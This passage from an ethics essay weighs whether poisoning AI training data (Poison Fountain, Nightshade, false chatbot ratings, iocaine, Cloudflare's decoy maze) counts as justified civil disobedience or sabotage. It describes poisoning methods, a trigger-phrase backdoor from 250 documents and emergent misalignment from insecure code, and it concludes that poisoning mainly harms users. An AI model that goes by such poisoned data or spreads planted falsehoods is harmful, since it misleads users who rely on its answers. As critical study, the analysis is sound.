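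They also cite the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that civil disobedience, though illegal, helps to keep a constitutional system stable. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls defines it as a public, non-violent and conscientious act against the law, usually done to change a law or government policy. People who commit it accept the legal consequences, which shows that they respect the law in general. The campaigns meet these conditions only in part.

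| Rawls's condition | Poison Fountain | r/poisonai | Artists using Nightshade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | The project is; its members and the planted code are not | Yes, anyone can read the posts | Only if the artist says so |
| Non-violent | Towards people, yes; it does aim to damage property | Yes | Yes |
| Conscientious | Apparently | Partly, though much of it is a joke | Yes |
| Aimed at law or policy | No | Not clearly | Mainly at what companies do |
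| Accepts the consequences | No, the members are anonymous | Unclear, since members use pseudonyms | Unclear, since it may be legal |

Publicity is the hardest condition for poisoning to meet. If protesters announced which pages were false, the company could remove them, so most poisoning works only while it stays hidden. Rawls required openness because he saw civil disobedience as an appeal to the public's sense of justice. Hiding a bug in training data doesn't make that appeal, even if the people who planted it explain why on a website.

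Parks, by contrast, refused openly, and the police arrested her. Thousands of Black residents then boycotted the buses for 13 months. They withheld their fares, which makes the boycott a better precedent for a data strike than for false input.

Poison Fountain's aim doesn't fit civil disobedience either. Its organisers think regulation can't solve the problem because AI is already widely available, and the member who spoke to The Register called the project a "weapon". Rawls also thought people should normally try legal appeals first and turn to disobedience when those fail, but copyright lawsuits and campaigns for regulation are still under way.

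Protesters could come closer to Rawls's standard if they signed their names, chose harmless falsehoods and published a list of the planted pages after a fixed time. The public would then learn what they had done and why, and companies could clean their data.

### What the law says

Tanner and colleagues say the legal position of individuals is unclear. They say that criminal penalties may apply under US or UK laws on computer fraud and misuse, and that interfering with a model would probably breach an AI company's terms of service. The risk of breaching the terms is greater for someone who gives a chatbot false ratings, because users accept the terms when they sign up. A website owner who has never used the company's products may have no contract with it. The EU's AI Act instead requires AI companies to take measures to prevent and detect poisoning.

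Some altered data even has official support. Monash University and the Australian Federal Police built Silverer, a tool that lets people alter their own photos to prevent them from being turned into deepfakes. If an artist's use of Nightshade is just as lawful, it isn't civil disobedience on Rawls's definition, though it may still be right or wrong.

### Sabotage as defence

Defenders of covert poisoning can reply that civil disobedience is the wrong standard. The philosopher Candice Delmas argues that "uncivil" acts against injustice, including covert and evasive ones, can sometimes be justified too. The closest comparison is sabotage by environmentalists. *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?* (Arridge, 2023) defends some of it as a way of protecting other people.

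Arridge's argument starts with self-defence. If Bob is about to break your arm, you may break his finger to stop him, because by attacking you he has lost his claim not to suffer that harm. You may not kill him to save your arm, since that would be out of proportion. Arridge then argues that some companies knowingly and avoidably do serious harm to others by heating the climate. Victims, or people acting for them, therefore have a justification for sabotaging those companies' property if the sabotage is proportionate and effective. Other considerations can still outweigh such a justification. For example, you may not break Bob's finger if that would do enormous harm to an innocent bystander.

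Proportionality is a weak objection to Poison Fountain, because almost any damage to AI looks small if AI really might end the human species. The case for the project then depends almost entirely on whether the sabotage would work, and the member who spoke to The Register said there was "no way to stop the advance of this technology". Someone who believes that can't easily justify the project as a defence, unless it would at least slow the advance.

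The project could also make AI more dangerous by helping to create the kind of powerful, malicious model its organisers fear. Researchers first saw emergent misalignment in models fine-tuned on insecure code. Those models trained on a concentrated set of bad examples, so a little faulty code spread through a vast pretraining dataset probably wouldn't have the same effect, but Poison Fountain's organisers hope to supply far more.

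Artists, by contrast, are defending their income and control of their work, so they can justify much less harm. But Nightshade is also less dangerous, since the likely result is a picture that the user can see is bad.

### Harm to users

Arridge recognises that blowing up a pipeline could injure bystanders, and suggests that saboteurs could reduce the risk by choosing remote targets or warning people nearby. Someone who plants false facts can't easily do either. A pipeline company loses money when its pipeline stops working, even if nobody is hurt, whereas a chatbot company loses money from poisoning mainly when its product gives people bad answers. Unless the company catches the problem before release, the protest works by harming users.

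Tanner and colleagues' example of salting a hotel's sugar works the same way, because it hurts the hotel by hurting its guests. But the guests taste the salt at once and put down the cup. A parent who is wrongly told that an opened jar of baby food keeps for two weeks gets no such warning. Tanner and colleagues themselves worry that people trust AI systems so much that poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist.

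Hurting users may also take much less false input than putting pressure on a company. In the earlier example, one false vote led a chatbot to give the wrong answer to ten more parents in a million. Those ten parents might act on it, but no company would notice the change in its revenue. If protesters planted enough false data to be noticed, the company would have a reason to find and remove it.

Some optimism about poisoning comes from misreading the evidence. Tanner and colleagues write that 250 documents could compromise the outputs of models of any size, but the experiment behind that claim changed only the models' responses to a rare trigger phrase. To damage a model's ordinary answers, protesters would probably have to raise the share of bad text in the training data, which is much harder.

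Arridge gives two replies to a similar worry, that sabotage could raise oil prices and hurt the poor. The first is that many other people's decisions come between the sabotage and the price rise, so the saboteur may not be responsible for it. This is somewhat persuasive when an AI company trains on anything it finds and does little checking, but it doesn't help a protester who was counting on the company to pass the falsehood on. The second is that a temporary harm to people now may be worth a far greater benefit to future generations, but that benefit again depends on the sabotage working.

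Sabotage can also be fairer than other protests. Ten-Herng Lai and Chong-Ming Lim, whose work Arridge discusses, point out that blocking a road burdens drivers who bear little responsibility for climate change, whereas destroying a polluter's equipment burdens the polluter. Feeding a chatbot false facts seems more like blocking a road, because it can mislead users who bear little responsibility for what the company does.

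### Which systems suffer most

The companies that protesters most want to hurt are the best able to protect themselves. TechRadar argues that hospitals, banks and government agencies are more exposed than ChatGPT or Gemini, because their systems often rely on narrower datasets and go through fewer checks. But a hospital model trained only on patient records wouldn't learn anything from a false Reddit post. The danger is greater for a small developer that builds a medical chatbot from public web pages and can't afford a large team to clean them.

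DuckDuckGo's experience supports the same conclusion. The group objects to AI in general, but it embarrassed a small search engine that lets users turn AI features off. OpenAI and Google, which both have deals with Reddit to train on its users' posts, seem to have suffered nothing comparable.

Sabotage may still work by making an activity more expensive. Arridge notes that the threat of damage can discourage companies from investing in polluting equipment, even if each act of sabotage achieves little. Poisoned web pages could likewise make AI companies spend more on filtering and give them a reason to pay for data they can trust, which artists and publishers who want to sell licences would welcome. But large companies could bear the cost more easily than small ones, so the protest might leave fewer companies in control of the market.

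A protest can also damage its own cause. The evidence is mixed, but Arridge leans towards the view that radicals make moderates look reasonable, as some historians argue about the civil rights movement. A company facing poisoned data might find an artists' union easier to deal with. Or the company might persuade the public that critics of AI are vandals, especially if someone followed planted medical advice.

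### Whether protesters could simply refuse

The lack of consent to scraping most strengthens the case for poisoning when companies have ignored people's refusals. Self-defence has a similar rule, which many philosophers state as a duty to use the least harmful effective means. Arridge thinks this is too strict. If an attacker is so ticklish that a feather would stop him, you may still hit him, since you couldn't have known about the feather and it might have failed. On his view, a milder option rules out a harsher one only if you could reasonably know about it and expect it to work.

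Website owners have some evidence that milder ways of keeping scrapers out fail. Bailey, in *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, calls robots.txt, the file that asks crawlers to stay away, a social contract that companies have deliberately broken. He expects that owners who block particular internet addresses will have to keep blocking new ones indefinitely. Alden (2026), in *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine*, reports that AI scrapers sometimes send so many requests that they amount to an attack on a site. Some owners respond with iocaine, a program that feeds crawlers nonsense in the hope of making scraping unprofitable. These owners are protecting their own sites and, unlike Poison Fountain's organisers, would presumably be content if the crawlers went away.

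Chatbot users have a much weaker justification for false input. Most can turn off training in their settings, use a temporary chat or skip the rating buttons. Someone who votes for a false answer when they could refuse openly has chosen the more harmful option without needing to.

Reddit users fall somewhere in between. They never negotiated with Google or OpenAI, and Reddit sells access to what they write. But they can stop posting, and a person who writes false stories so that AI companies will take them can hardly complain that the companies took them without consent.

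Even if a company has ignored a clear refusal, its wrongdoing doesn't justify harming its users. If a thief keeps taking cakes from a baker's windowsill, she does little wrong by salting one to give him an unpleasant mouthful. But if she knows he sells the slices at a school fair, the theft doesn't excuse putting something harmful in the cake.

### Decoys made of facts

The internet company Cloudflare has tried to frustrate scrapers without telling them anything false. Its *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) reports that AI crawlers make more than 50 billion requests to its network every day, just under 1 per cent of the total. When a crawler ignores the instructions of a website that has turned on AI Labyrinth, Cloudflare shows it links to a maze of AI-generated pages instead of blocking it, so that it wastes time and computing power and collects less data that is useful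 for training.

Cloudflare says it chose decoys because blocking a crawler alerts its operator, who then changes tactics. The maze also helps to identify crawlers, since a person is unlikely to follow four links into it. Human visitors can't see the links, and the pages carry instructions for search engines not to list them.

The company says it uses real facts because it doesn't want to create inaccurate content that spreads misinformation on the internet. The pages contain scientific facts unrelated to the site the crawler was visiting. This removes the main objection to poisoning, because a model trained on the pages might learn something irrelevant, but nobody has set out to teach it a falsehood that could hurt a user.

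It isn't perfectly honest, however. Cloudflare wants the pages to be convincing enough to keep a crawler going, and although their statements are true, they mislead the crawler's operator about what is on the site. That deception seems easy to justify, because it affects only someone who has ignored a request to stay out.

The facts may not all be right either. An AI model writes the pages, and Cloudflare doesn't explain how it checks them. In the same post, the company calls the maze "AI-generated nonsense", which is hard to reconcile with its promise of accuracy. Tanner and colleagues also count feeding models their own outputs as a kind of data poisoning, so a very large amount of such text might make a model worse even if every sentence were true. A crawler that Cloudflare hasn't verified could also belong to a researcher investigating AI companies, who would get the same decoys.

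AI Labyrinth would suit a website owner who wants to be left alone, but not the organisers of Poison Fountain, who want to damage models as well as deny them data. If a parenting site served crawlers accurate pages about volcanoes, the AI company would lose the site's advice on baby food, but the decoys wouldn't mislead any parent into thinking that a jar keeps for two weeks. The model would still lose one honest source on how long a jar does keep, as it would if the owner had blocked the crawler.
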